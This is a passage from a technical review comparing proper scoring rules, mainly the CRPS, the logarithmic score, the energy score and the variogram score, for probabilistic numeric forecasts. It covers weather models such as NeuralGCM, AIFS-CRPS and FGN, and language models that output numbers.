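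Du concludes that the CRPS does not reliably reward probability placed near the outcome. He traces the belief that it does to Staël von Holstein, who proved that the RPS is sensitive to distance under a restrictive definition of distance but noted that the result fails under another. The score is guaranteed to get worse if a forecaster moves probability farther out on the same side of the outcome, because the gap between the two running totals grows at every step in between. Changing E into D moves probability on both sides at once, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

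Either ranking can be reasonable. A baker who expected to sell 10 loaves and pays for every loaf too many or too few might prefer D, because its errors never exceed 4. Someone who wants to know whether 10 was possible should prefer E.

Du also gives a training example in which the truth is always close to 0 and the model can only produce distributions with two humps a fixed distance apart. Minimising the CRPS centres the humps around 0, which leaves the truth in the gap between them, whereas minimising the logarithmic score puts one hump on the truth. A model that writes digits can usually produce a single hump, so this danger is greater for forecasts built from a rigid formula.

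### Outliers and forecasts without a density

The usual practical argument for the CRPS is robustness, because a few extreme outcomes have less influence on the average score. For a normal forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, moving the outcome from 5 to 10 raises the logarithmic score from 13.4 to 50.9 and the CRPS from 4.4 to 9.4. The logarithmic score grows with the square of the distance, while the CRPS grows in proportion to it.

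Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that this contrast depends on the forecast. For a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, both scores grow in proportion to the distance. This growth still has no upper limit, so their robust CRPS caps every distance |x − y| at a constant c, and it remains proper. When they corrupted one observation in simulated spatial data, the correct model scored best more often under the capped scores than under the uncapped ones.

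Defenders of the logarithmic score can reply that an extreme outcome may be a real event that the forecaster had nearly ruled out, rather than a typing error, in which case a heavy penalty is deserved. A language model's distribution over digits also has no built-in tail shape, so if the model assigns a probability of one in a million to a remote value, the penalty is 13.8 however remote the value is.

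The CRPS also needs no density, as *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) notes. An evaluator can therefore estimate it from repeated answers when a provider hides its model's token probabilities. When those probabilities are available, the logarithmic score of a number is as easy to compute as the CRPS.

Ehm and Gneiting find both locality and sensitivity to distance appealing and do not think either is clearly more compelling. In their experience, local and non-local scores usually give similar results. On 23,691 temperature forecasts for the North American Pacific Northwest, the same one of two methods did slightly better on all five scores used. Those five did not include the CRPS or any other distance-sensitive score. A few calculations show where to expect the logarithmic score and the CRPS to disagree.

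### Halving and doubling the width

Let the truth be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the forecaster report the right mean but a standard deviation of s. The expected CRPS is

(√(2(1 + s²)) − s) / √π,

which is 0.564 for an honest report. The expected logarithmic score exceeds its minimum by

ln s + 1/(2s²) − ½.

| Reported standard deviation | Extra CRPS | Extra logarithmic score (nats) |
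|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 0.234 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.32 |
| 2.83 | 0.234 | 0.60 |

The columns have different units, so only comparisons within a column mean anything. Under the CRPS, doubling the width costs twice as much as halving it. Under the logarithmic score, halving costs two and a half times as much as doubling. The CRPS is therefore the milder score on overconfidence. Even a forecaster who claims complete certainty pays no more CRPS than one whose standard deviation is 2.83 times too large. (The Hyvärinen score is the harshest on overconfidence, with an extra 9 for halving and 0.56 for doubling.)

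The factor of two arises because the extra CRPS is the integral of the squared gap between the reported and true cumulative probabilities. A forecast with twice the true width produces the same gaps as one with half the true width, but stretched over twice the range of values. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS favours the narrower of two such reports for every distribution that can be rescaled this way. The logarithmic score favours the wider report for the normal, exponential, Laplace and most other families they examined. It scores the two equally for the Cauchy distribution and favours the narrower for the inverse gamma.

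*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) seems to contradict this. It found that the logarithmic score penalizes errors towards more uncertainty less than errors towards less, while the CRPS penalizes both equally. But Machete compared a forecast that adds an error to the true density with one that subtracts the same error, and halving and doubling a width do not produce equal and opposite errors in this sense. If the true chance of rain is 70%, for example, reports of 60% and 80% have the same squared error, but the extra logarithmic score is 0.022 for the more uncertain report of 60% and 0.028 for the report of 80%. Since the CRPS adds up squared errors over thresholds, it also treats equal and opposite errors alike.

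The asymmetry affects real rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored the leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths in a public forecasting hub. The hub's combined forecast came first under both scores, but one team ranked sixth under the logarithmic score and second under the CRPS. Forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic score as under the CRPS, and the reverse held for those with narrow ones. The same pattern appeared in a competition to forecast retail sales.

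The CRPS has its minimum at the true width, but it pushes a model towards that width less strongly when the predicted distribution is too narrow than when it is too wide by the same factor. This is a drawback for language models, because later tuning often leaves them overconfident.

### Forecasts made of spikes

Now suppose the forecaster has n past observations from the true distribution G and reports them as they are, with a spike of probability 1/n on each. At any threshold x, the reported cumulative probability is the share of the n observations at or below x. This share is right on average and has variance G(x)(1 − G(x))/n. The expected extra CRPS is therefore

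(1/n) ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

The integral is the expected CRPS of the true distribution, which no forecaster can avoid. So the spikes raise the score by a fraction 1/n, which is 10% with ten observations and 1% with a hundred. Twelve spikes raise the score about as much as a smooth normal curve of half the right width does.

If a forecast for a fair die uses the face frequencies from ten past rolls, its expected RPS is 1.07, compared with 0.97 for a forecaster who knows that the die is fair. Its expected logarithmic score, however, is infinite, because there is a 16% chance that the next roll shows a face that did not come up in the ten. The forecast gave that face zero probability, so the penalty is infinite.

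Statisticians disagree about whether the logarithmic score's infinite penalty is desirable. Buchweitz and colleagues cite Benedetti for the view that it makes forecasters consider every possible event, and Selten for the objection that forecasters must then invent tiny probabilities to avoid the penalty. A common fix is to add one imaginary observation of each value. With ten real rolls of a die and six imaginary ones, a face that never came up gets a probability of 1/16, so the penalty is 2.77 if it comes up next.

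The CRPS barely penalises lumps in a predicted distribution because the excesses and gaps nearly cancel in the running totals of probability. Suppose all whole numbers from 1 to 100 are equally likely, but a model assigns no probability to multiples of ten and moves each one's share to the number just below. The running total is then wrong by 0.01 at ten places, and the squared errors add 0.001 to the expected score of 16.7 that even a perfect forecast would receive. The CRPS rises by only 0.006%, although one outcome in ten is a number to which the model assigns no probability. Ansari found gaps of this kind when tuned models picked random numbers, and an evaluator who looked only at the CRPS would miss them.

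Training with the CRPS does not remove such lumps either. As with cross-entropy, any smoothing has to come from the model.

### Questions on different scales

A forecast in seconds has 60 times the CRPS of the same forecast in minutes. This is harmless within a single question, because every forecaster's score changes by the same factor. But questions with wide uncertainty dominate an average over many questions.

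Two forecasters answer two questions whose true distributions are normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 100. One forecaster reports the exact distribution for the first question and a standard deviation 10% too large for the second. The other reports half the right standard deviation for the first and the exact distribution for the second. The table shows how far each forecaster's total score over both questions exceeds the minimum.

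| Forecaster | Extra CRPS | Extra logarithmic score | Extra scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact on the narrow question, 10% too wide on the wide one | 0.134 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Half the right width on the narrow question, exact on the wide one | 0.046 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The CRPS ranks the second forecaster first, because a small relative error on the wide question outweighs a large one on the narrow question. The logarithmic score depends only on the relative errors. So does the scaled CRPS, which Bolin and Wallin propose as a remedy. With the sign turned so that lower is better, it is

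SCRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the distance to the outcome relative to the forecast's own spread, and the second charges for spread, so that a forecaster cannot win by reporting enormous uncertainty. The score is strictly proper and needs only draws. It also changes the balance between the two errors of width: in the normal example, halving costs 0.23 and doubling 0.14, so overconfidence becomes the dearer mistake.

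Bolin and Wallin simulated a 600-step series with changing volatility and found that the scaled CRPS selected the correct model about as often as the logarithmic score, while the ordinary CRPS did so considerably less often. They also scored a model of pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out the roughly 20 segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS but changed the average scaled CRPS much less.

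The scaled CRPS divides by the forecast's spread, so it cannot be computed for a single number or a set of identical draws. A tuned language model can easily produce such a set. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to the spread, but the results then depend on the constant.

One simpler remedy is to divide each question's CRPS by a number fixed in advance, such as the historical spread of that quantity, which keeps the score proper. Dividing by a reference forecast's score on the same outcomes is common, but Bolin and Wallin warn that such skill scores are in general improper. Another simple remedy is to compute the CRPS on the logarithm of the quantity, if the quantity is always positive and relative errors are what matter.

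Sometimes the user wants the score to depend on scale. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease cases by county. A score that weighs relative errors equally would give each inhabitant of a small county more importance than each inhabitant of a large one.

### Extremes

The CRPS distinguishes poorly between small probabilities. Suppose 99% of shipments arrive on time and 1% arrive ten days late, and a forecaster puts the chance of delay at 0.1%. This tenfold underestimate raises the expected CRPS by 0.8% but the expected logarithmic score by 25%.

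An evaluator who is worried about extremes may be tempted to give extra weight to the cases where one occurred. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, explain why this fails: multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If only the late shipments count, the best forecast is that every shipment will be late. The weight has to go inside the integral instead, on the thresholds:

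∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

Setting w to 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it gives a proper score for the upper tail alone. Setting it to 2 above and 1 below gives a strictly proper score that still evaluates the whole distribution. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also construct a scaled version for places where extremes differ in size. The weights change how much each threshold counts, but the penalty at each one is still the squared error of a probability, so probabilities of 0.1% and 1% remain hard to tell apart.

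The logarithmic score has a counterpart, the censored likelihood score, which uses the density at the outcome when the outcome exceeds the threshold and the total probability below the threshold otherwise. Yan and colleagues' loss for bounded records uses the same approach.

No average score can establish whether a forecast's far tail is correct. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues discuss proofs by Taillardat and colleagues and by Brehmer and Strokorb that mix a share ε of a much heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. The heavy tail then governs the most extreme values however small ε is, but a small enough ε brings the expected score as close to the optimum as one likes. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that the same construction can give a distribution any variance, and nobody gives up scoring ordinary forecasts for that reason. The limit comes from the data, because with 1,000 outcomes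 and a share of one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none came from the heavy tail.

### Fitting the same model with each score

The first consideration in choosing a score to fit a model is how much data each one needs. If the model can represent the true distribution, maximum likelihood estimation, which minimises the logarithmic score, uses the data most efficiently. For a normal distribution, minimum-CRPS estimation needs about 5% more observations to estimate the mean with the same precision, and about 24% more for the standard deviation. *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models* (2013) reports a larger loss for one model of joint extremes, where minimum-CRPS estimation was about half as efficient as maximum likelihood.

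If the model cannot represent the true distribution, fitting it with the logarithmic score and fitting it with the CRPS lead to different approximations. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, using temperature forecasts for 11 sites in central Europe. Each regression turned the mean and spread of a set of weather simulations into a full predictive distribution. They fitted every regression once with each score and tried the normal distribution and two distributions with heavier tails, the logistic and Student's t.

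At an Alpine site, the normal distribution's tails were too light for the data. Fitting by maximum likelihood widened the whole distribution to accommodate occasional large errors, so at some lead times the 90% intervals contained too many observations. Fitting by the CRPS gave narrower intervals that contained too few. The CRPS fit was better calibrated in the middle of the distribution and worse in the tails. With Student's t, whose tails can adapt, the two fits were almost the same and both were much better calibrated.

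Across all sites and lead times, each method did better on the score it was fitted with. Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t lowered the CRPS in 80% of the regressions fitted with the CRPS and in 86% of those fitted with the logarithmic score. Gebetsberger and colleagues therefore don't recommend one method over the other, and treat a difference between the two fits as a sign that the distribution has the wrong shape. In simulations where they gave the model the correct shape, both methods recovered the true coefficients, and the estimates varied slightly less with the logarithmic score.

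A model that writes digits can produce a distribution of almost any shape, which puts it closer to the second situation. Maximum likelihood then has the advantage in principle. This is consistent with Yan and colleagues' result, which favoured cross-entropy but was inconclusive. The case for training with the CRPS is stronger when data or model flexibility is limited and larger errors do more harm.

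### Which score for which purpose

Du recommends that every evaluation include the logarithmic score. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of tabular data, reports several proper scores because it is not designed for a single application. It advises users to choose a score based on which part of the distribution matters to them. The table applies that advice to numeric forecasts from language models.

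| Purpose | Score | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a flexible model to plentiful, clean data | Logarithmic | Rounded or bounded records need an interval loss |
| Finding overconfidence, or values wrongly treated as impossible | Logarithmic | Needs token probabilities; a few outcomes can dominate |
| Grading repeated answers without token probabilities | CRPS | Barely registers gaps and lumps |
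| Comparing distributions with single-number forecasts | CRPS | Mild on forecasts that are too narrow |
| Costs that grow with the size of the error | CRPS, in the unit in which the costs arise | Rankings can change with the unit |
| Averaging over quantities of very different sizes | Logarithmic or scaled CRPS | The scaled CRPS fails if all draws agree |
| Data with recording errors | Robust CRPS | Also discounts real extremes |
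| Events beyond a threshold | Threshold-weighted CRPS or censored likelihood | Fix the threshold before seeing the outcomes |

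## How weather models are trained with the CRPS and the energy score

Weather centres forecast probabilities by running a simulation many times. Each run, or member, starts from a slightly different estimate of the current weather, and random disturbances during the run represent errors in the simulation itself. The result is an ensemble, such as 50 possible temperatures for Seattle on Thursday, rather than a probability density. The logarithmic score is infinite whenever the actual temperature falls between two members, but the CRPS can score the ensemble directly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses the CRPS for the headline scores of its ensemble forecasts of precipitation and of temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 km.

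### Correcting an ensemble with a fitted curve

Raw ensembles are often biased and too narrow. In 2005 Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed replacing the members x₁, …, xₘ with a normal distribution whose mean and variance are

μ = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ and σ² = c + dS²,

where S² is the variance of the members. When d is positive, the forecast is wider on days when the members disagree. The coefficients are the ones that give the lowest average CRPS on past forecasts. For a normal distribution no sampling is necessary, because the CRPS has an exact formula:

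σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution.

The 2005 paper tested the method on two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. For sea-level pressure, the root-mean-square error was 9% lower than that of an ensemble corrected only for bias, and the forecast distributions were much better calibrated. ECMWF later tried several corrections on forecasts for individual weather stations and got the best results with this one. Gebetsberger and colleagues fitted regressions of the same type with both scores.

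The correction treats each station and each variable separately. A flood manager needs the total rainfall over a river basin, but separate curves for each station don't show how often all the stations are wet together.

### Training a network on a few members

Early neural weather models gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. This loss favours the average of the plausible outcomes, so when a storm could pass either north or south of a city, the best forecast under it is a blurred storm over both paths. A sharp storm forecast on the wrong path is penalised twice, once where it was forecast and once where it occurred. Ensembles built from such networks tended to have too little spread.

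To train a network with the CRPS, researchers feed it random noise along with the current weather. Different noise produces different forecasts, and the loss compares K of these forecasts with the weather that followed. Because the noise is an input, the optimiser can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect each forecast, and therefore the loss.

K has to be small, because every member requires another run of the network. The obvious way to estimate the CRPS from K members is

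(1/K) Σ |xⱼ − y| − (1/2K²) Σ Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

The double sum has K² pairs, but K of them compare a member with itself and contribute nothing. The second term, which rewards spread, therefore averages only (K − 1)/K of its value for the underlying distribution. The formula is correct for the distribution made up of just the K members, but the network is supposed to learn the distribution they are drawn from, and when K is small it gets a lower loss by drawing them too close together.

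To calculate the size of the effect, suppose the truth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the network draws its K members from a normal distribution with the right mean and a standard deviation of s. The expected loss is then proportional to √(2(1 + s²)) − cs, where c = (K − 1)/K, and is smallest at s = c/√(2 − c²).

| Members | Share of spread credited | Best standard deviation | Actual coverage of the 90% interval |
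|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.38 | 47% |
| 4 | 75% | 0.63 | 70% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 0.79 | 80% |
| 50 | 98% | 0.96 | 89% |

The fair CRPS removes the bias by dividing the double sum by 2K(K − 1) instead of 2K². Its expected value is the CRPS of the underlying distribution for any K of at least 2, so s = 1 is the best choice again. With two members it is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

If both members are on the same side of the outcome, this equals the distance to the nearer one. If they are on opposite sides, it is zero however far apart they are, so training penalises excessive width only through examples in which both members land far from the outcome on the same side.

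In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out a related fault that affects larger ensembles. Suppose all but one of K members equal the outcome exactly, and the last is a distance d away. The average error is d/K, and the fair CRPS subtracts a credit for spread that is also d/K, so the loss is zero however large d is. Exact ties are unlikely with precise decimals, but these networks compute with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which makes ties more common, and whole numbers make them more common still. If a language model answers 20 seven times and 900 once, and the truth is 20, the fair CRPS of the eight answers is zero.

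Lang and colleagues address this with the almost fair CRPS, which adds 95% of the fair score to 5% of the plain one. In the example with 900, the plain score is 13.75 and the almost fair score is 0.69, so the stray answer is penalized again. However, the almost fair score has a small bias towards narrow forecasts. With two members, a forecast gets credit for 97.5% of its spread, and the best standard deviation in the normal example becomes 0.95.

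Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) explain in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* why two members can be enough, even though more would give a steadier estimate. The loss for one starting date is noisy because the members are random and because the atmosphere produced only one outcome. Extra members reduce only the first kind of noise, whereas an extra starting date with its own outcome reduces both. They therefore used their computing budget for more dates.

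### Three weather models and a diffusion rival

Kochkov and colleagues' model, NeuralGCM, combines a conventional solver for large-scale air movement with a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. The other two models in the table, ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS and Google DeepMind's FGN, are entirely neural networks. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN.

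| | NeuralGCM | AIFS-CRPS | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members in training | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2 |
| Loss | Fair CRPS on grid points and on large-scale waves | Almost fair CRPS on grid points | Fair CRPS on grid points |
| Source of randomness | Random fields with learned correlations in space and time | Separate noise at each point of an internal grid | One list of 32 random numbers per step |
| Main comparison | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | GenCast, a diffusion model |

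NeuralGCM used a much coarser grid than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble but had a lower CRPS for almost all variables, heights and lead times in 2020. ECMWF was ahead at very short range. On average, the spread of NeuralGCM's members also matched the size of its errors. AIFS-CRPS scored 5–20% better than the physics-based ensemble for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, and its individual forecasts stayed sharp for the full 15 days. It did worse in the stratosphere, which had little weight in the loss, and for precipitation in the second week. Its ensembles were also too wide for several variables outside the tropics. Lang and colleagues attribute the excess width largely to the starting conditions, which came from the physics-based system and contain extra disturbances to widen that system's forecasts.

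GenCast shows that a model can reach an excellent CRPS without training on it. It is a diffusion model, which begins with pure noise and refines it over many passes through a network until it resembles a possible state of the weather. It learns to remove noise from whole weather maps, so its training target is the joint distribution of all the variables at all the locations. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, report a significantly lower CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, with calibration as good or better.

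FGN then beat GenCast on 99.9% of such combinations, by 6.5% on average. Its average forecasts of cyclone tracks three to five days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's made a day later. FGN also needs only one pass per time step, so it produced a 15-day forecast eight times as fast. The models differ in more than their losses, since FGN combines four separately trained networks, each about three times the size of GenCast, and takes 6-hour steps instead of 12-hour ones. But a single, smaller network that Alet and colleagues trained one step at a time still outperformed GenCast almost everywhere.

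Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*. They trained networks to imitate simulations of four physical systems on 64 × 64 grids. One network used the almost fair CRPS with eight members. The other used flow matching, a relative of diffusion that moves noise towards the data along a learned path, here in 50 steps. Both main networks had about 80 million parameters and a limit of 94 GPU-hours. In the table, coverage error is the average gap between stated and actual coverage, for intervals with stated coverage from 5% to 95%.

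| System | Coverage error, CRPS | Coverage error, flow matching | Time per sample, CRPS | Time per sample, flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advection and diffusion | 0.04 | 0.02 | 15 ms | 672 ms |
| Fluid flow | 0.12 | 0.28 | 15 ms | 715 ms |
| Chemical reaction | 0.20 | 0.18 | 14 ms | 687 ms |
| Quantum fluid | 0.04 | 0.24 | 15 ms | 647 ms |

The CRPS network was much better calibrated than the flow model on two systems and about as well calibrated on the others. However, the flow model worked on compressed maps, as such models commonly do to save time. When Greenbury and colleagues trained it on the full maps, its coverage was comparable to the CRPS network's, which suggests that compression, rather than the objective, was the main cause of the gap. The CRPS network's method does make it faster at sampling, because it needs one pass instead of 50. But it was slower to train, taking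 about seven times as long per pass through the data with eight members.

Training on the CRPS did not guarantee good calibration either. In some runs the coverage got worse while the validation loss was still falling, as if the network were coming to minimise absolute error alone. Greenbury and colleagues therefore chose checkpoints by the Winkler score, which is the width of an interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 10 to 20 therefore scores 10 if it contains the outcome and 30 if the outcome is 21.

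Kent and Turner (2026), in *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition*, call CRPS training the state of the art and say it is more accurate and takes less compute than diffusion or flow matching. In the controlled comparison, sampling from the CRPS-trained models did take less compute, but the two approaches were broadly comparable in accuracy.

### Variables that move together

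These losses average the CRPS over variables and locations, so they don't measure whether a forecast gets the correlations right. Suppose the temperature forecast errors for two neighbouring towns are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A forecast with the right distribution for each town but no correlation gets the same average CRPS as the perfect forecast. But its 90% interval for the sum of the two temperatures, which might affect electricity demand, would contain the outcome only 78% of the time.

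The energy score uses the straight-line distance between whole lists of numbers:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β.

X and X′ are independent draws of the whole list, and β is usually 1, which gives the CRPS when the list has one entry. The score is strictly proper for any β between 0 and 2 (for distributions whose average distances are finite), because the energy distance between two distributions is zero only when they are the same (Székely and Rizzo, *Energy statistics*, 2013). At β = 2 the score is no longer strictly proper. The first term is then the squared error of the mean plus the total variance of the forecast, and the second term subtracts that variance. Only the squared error of the mean remains, so every forecast with the right mean gets the same score, however wide it is.

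In principle the energy score detects a wrong correlation, but only weakly. *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance* (2025) shows that, when distributions are close together, the score is more sensitive to differences in means than to differences in covariances, regardless of the number of variables. In the example of the two towns, leaving out the correlation raises the expected energy score by 2.9%, while halving both standard deviations raises it by 8.1%.

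The energy score becomes even less sensitive to missing correlations as the list gets longer. With 50 such pairs of towns, omitting all 50 correlations raises the score by only about 0.08%, while halving every standard deviation raises it by 8.1%. This happens because the distance adds up squared errors over all 100 towns, and that total varies little between draws whether the towns move in pairs or separately. With the logarithmic score, the extra penalty for omitting the correlations grows in proportion to the number of pairs, from 0.51 for one pair to 25.5 for 50. In both cases it is about a third of the penalty for halving the standard deviations.

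The variogram score looks at the differences between variables directly:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of variables, the weights w determine how much each pair counts, and p is often 0.5 or 1. If the forecast has neighbouring towns differing by 1.1 degrees on average when they really differ by 0.5, every such pair adds to the penalty.

| Score | Increase when the forecast omits the correlation of 0.8 |
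|---|---|
| Average CRPS of the two towns | 0% |
| CRPS of the sum of the two temperatures | 1.8% |
| Energy score, β = 1 | 2.9% |
| CRPS of the difference between the temperatures | 23% |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 268% |

These percentages overstate the differences somewhat, because scores also vary by different amounts from day to day, and a noisier score takes more days to reveal an error. The variogram score also misses some errors. Adding 10 degrees to the forecast for every town leaves all the differences between towns unchanged, so the score is proper but not strictly proper, and it should be used with another score such as the CRPS. It also requires variables in comparable units. With few draws, it favours forecasts that vary too little, much as the CRPS does, because random error in the estimated average difference adds to the squared gap.

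For NeuralGCM, Kochkov and colleagues applied the CRPS to extra quantities computed from each map, the strengths of its large-scale waves, instead of using either score. Each wave depends on temperatures or winds all over the globe, so a forecast with the wrong long-range correlations gets the wrong distribution of wave strengths. The researchers found these terms critical for good performance. The choice of quantity matters, since in the table a CRPS for the difference between the towns reveals the missing correlation far more clearly than a CRPS for their sum.

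FGN has no such term in its loss, yet its forecasts of regional averages and maxima beat GenCast's by 8.7% and 7.5%. Alet and colleagues credit the design of the network. FGN produces about 87 million numbers at each step, but all the randomness within any one of its four networks comes from the same 32 random numbers. The forecast for Paris can hardly vary independently of the forecast for Lyon, so the researchers suspect that the easiest way to get every location right is to learn how the locations are related. They stress that this isn't guaranteed, because a separate model for each location could reach a perfect CRPS with no correlations between locations. FGN's maps also show faint honeycomb patterns, possibly because using only 32 random numbers makes neighbouring points too dependent on each other.

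### Language models that write linked numbers

A language model that forecasts Monday's temperature and then Tuesday's computes Tuesday's probabilities after writing Monday's number, so cross-entropy tests how the two temperatures depend on each other. An average CRPS also tests this dependence if the training text supplies Monday's true value before the model forecasts Tuesday's. The average is then lowest when Monday's distribution is right and Tuesday's is right given Monday's value, which makes the joint distribution right. Weather models use the same approach from one time step to the next. But if the developer samples complete answers and scores each day separately, the average CRPS tests only each day's distribution. To test the dependence as well, the loss or reward needs an energy score, a variogram score, or a CRPS on a quantity that links the days, such as the change from Monday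 to Tuesday.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model, CALM, that was trained on the energy score from the start, though for speed rather than numeric forecasting. The method compresses each group of four tokens into a list of 128 numbers, from which a decoder recovers the tokens with more than 99.9% accuracy. CALM predicts the next list instead of the next token, which cuts the number of steps to a quarter. There is no fixed vocabulary of lists, so the model cannot compute a probability for each one and cannot be trained with cross-entropy. As in the weather models, a small network receives random noise and produces draws, and the loss is a fair estimate of the energy score from eight draws.

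Shao and colleagues measured performance with a version of the Brier score for runs of one to four tokens, in which higher is better. With β = 1 a small test model scored 4.70, and values from 1.25 to 1.75 gave 4.30 to 4.46. At β = 2 the Brier score dropped to zero, as the loss of strict properness would suggest. At β = 0.75 training failed, although the energy score is strictly proper there. They attribute the failure to exploding gradients, because the slope of a distance raised to a power below 1 grows without limit as the distance approaches zero. Strict properness does not guarantee that an optimiser can reach the optimum. Increasing the number of draws from two to eight raised the Brier score from 4.37 to 4.70. Twelve draws gave 4.72 but took 13% more computation than eight.

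The energy loss also outperformed diffusion and flow matching in the same role. CALM's advantage over conventional language models was efficiency. A CALM model with 371 million parameters scored 5.72, slightly below the 6.05 of a conventional model with 281 million, but used 44% less computation in training. When each list represented a single token, which removes the saving in steps, CALM performed worse than a conventional model and required more computation. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the greater difficulty of predicting continuous lists. The experiment shows that a language model can learn from an energy loss, but provides no evidence that it learns more from that loss than from cross-entropy. The loss also measured distance between compressed lists rather than between numbers, and nothing in the design ensures that the lists for "19" and "20" are close together.

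Weather forecasting also has denser data than most numeric questions for language models, and its targets repeat more often. GenCast trained on 40 years of global weather maps, and each step of FGN's training compares millions of forecast values with known ones, whereas a question about a company's revenue yields one number. The temperature at a given grid point also has thousands of past values.

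Weather variables also have fixed units, so Kochkov and colleagues could rescale each one by its typical change over 24 hours. They still had to adjust some weights by hand, and poor weighting can weaken forecasts, as it did for AIFS-CRPS in the stratosphere. A language model may have to forecast goals, dollars and years in a single batch, often without past data for calculating a typical change.

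Another obstacle is that the score can't be differentiated through a language model's sampled answers. A weather network's ensemble members are continuous outputs, so the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each one. A language model's sampled answer is a string of tokens, and a small change in the weights can't shift it gradually from 19 to 19.1. Training must either compute the score from the probabilities of all possible numbers or use it as a reward for sampled answers.

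An ordinary language model assigns probabilities to its outputs, which a weather ensemble does not. Some other forecasting models are designed to provide them too. In *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting*, Frion, Drumetz and colleagues (2026) built a network for physical and other time series around an invertible transformation. This makes the density of any predicted state computable, and they trained the network using likelihood. A language model with accessible token probabilities can also be trained this way, so the case for the CRPS has to rest on the benefit of accounting for how far a prediction is from the true value.

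## Training on ordered bins and quantiles

A numeric head is a small extra output layer that takes the model's internal state and produces a probability for each of a fixed set of bins, or a value for each of a fixed set of quantile levels. It produces the whole forecast in one pass, so any score with a formula can serve as the loss, without differentiating through sampled text. The drawbacks are that the number no longer appears in the text and that the software must be told where a forecast is due and in what unit. Most of the evidence on training such outputs comes from tables, time series and reinforcement learning, not from language models.

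### Losses for ordered bins

Binned cross-entropy is the logarithmic score of the bin that contains the outcome. Its optimum is the true distribution, down to the resolution of the bins, but shuffling the bins would not change the score.

The RPS takes the order of the bins into account. Machine-learning papers often call it the squared earth mover's distance. The plain earth mover's distance is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into another. For bins one step apart it equals Σ |Fₖ − Oₖ|, and the RPS squares each of those gaps before adding them. The squaring is essential because the plain distance can reward false certainty. Suppose the true chances of 1, 2 and 3 goals are 30%, 40% and 30%. Under the plain distance, the honest forecast has an average loss of 0.84, while a forecast of 2 goals with 100% probability has an average loss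 of only 0.60. Under the RPS, the honest forecast has the lower average loss, 0.42 compared with 0.60.

The gradient of the RPS shrinks toward zero when a model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong bin. This can stall training, though it doesn't matter when the RPS is only used to grade forecasts. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to a bin ten steps from the truth and 0.01 to the true bin. The slope of the loss with respect to the true bin's logit (its raw output before conversion to a probability) has a magnitude of 0.99 for cross-entropy and 0.20 for the RPS. If the true bin's probability is instead one in a million, the magnitudes are 1.00 and 0.00002. Adding some cross-entropy to the RPS avoids the stall, and the sum is still strictly proper.

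Cumulative-threshold methods turn the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions: is the value 0 or less, 1 or less, 2 or less? The loss adds up the cross-entropy of each answer:

−Σ [Oₖ ln Fₖ + (1 − Oₖ) ln(1 − Fₖ)].

Each term is strictly proper for its own question, so again only the true distribution minimizes the expected loss. The loss also grows with distance, because a forecast farther from the truth gets more of the questions wrong. In the earlier football example, the loss is 5.50 for the forecast with 0.6 on 8 goals and 0.92 for the one with 0.6 on 3 goals. Unlike the RPS, this loss is infinite if the forecast gives zero probability to the correct answer at any threshold.

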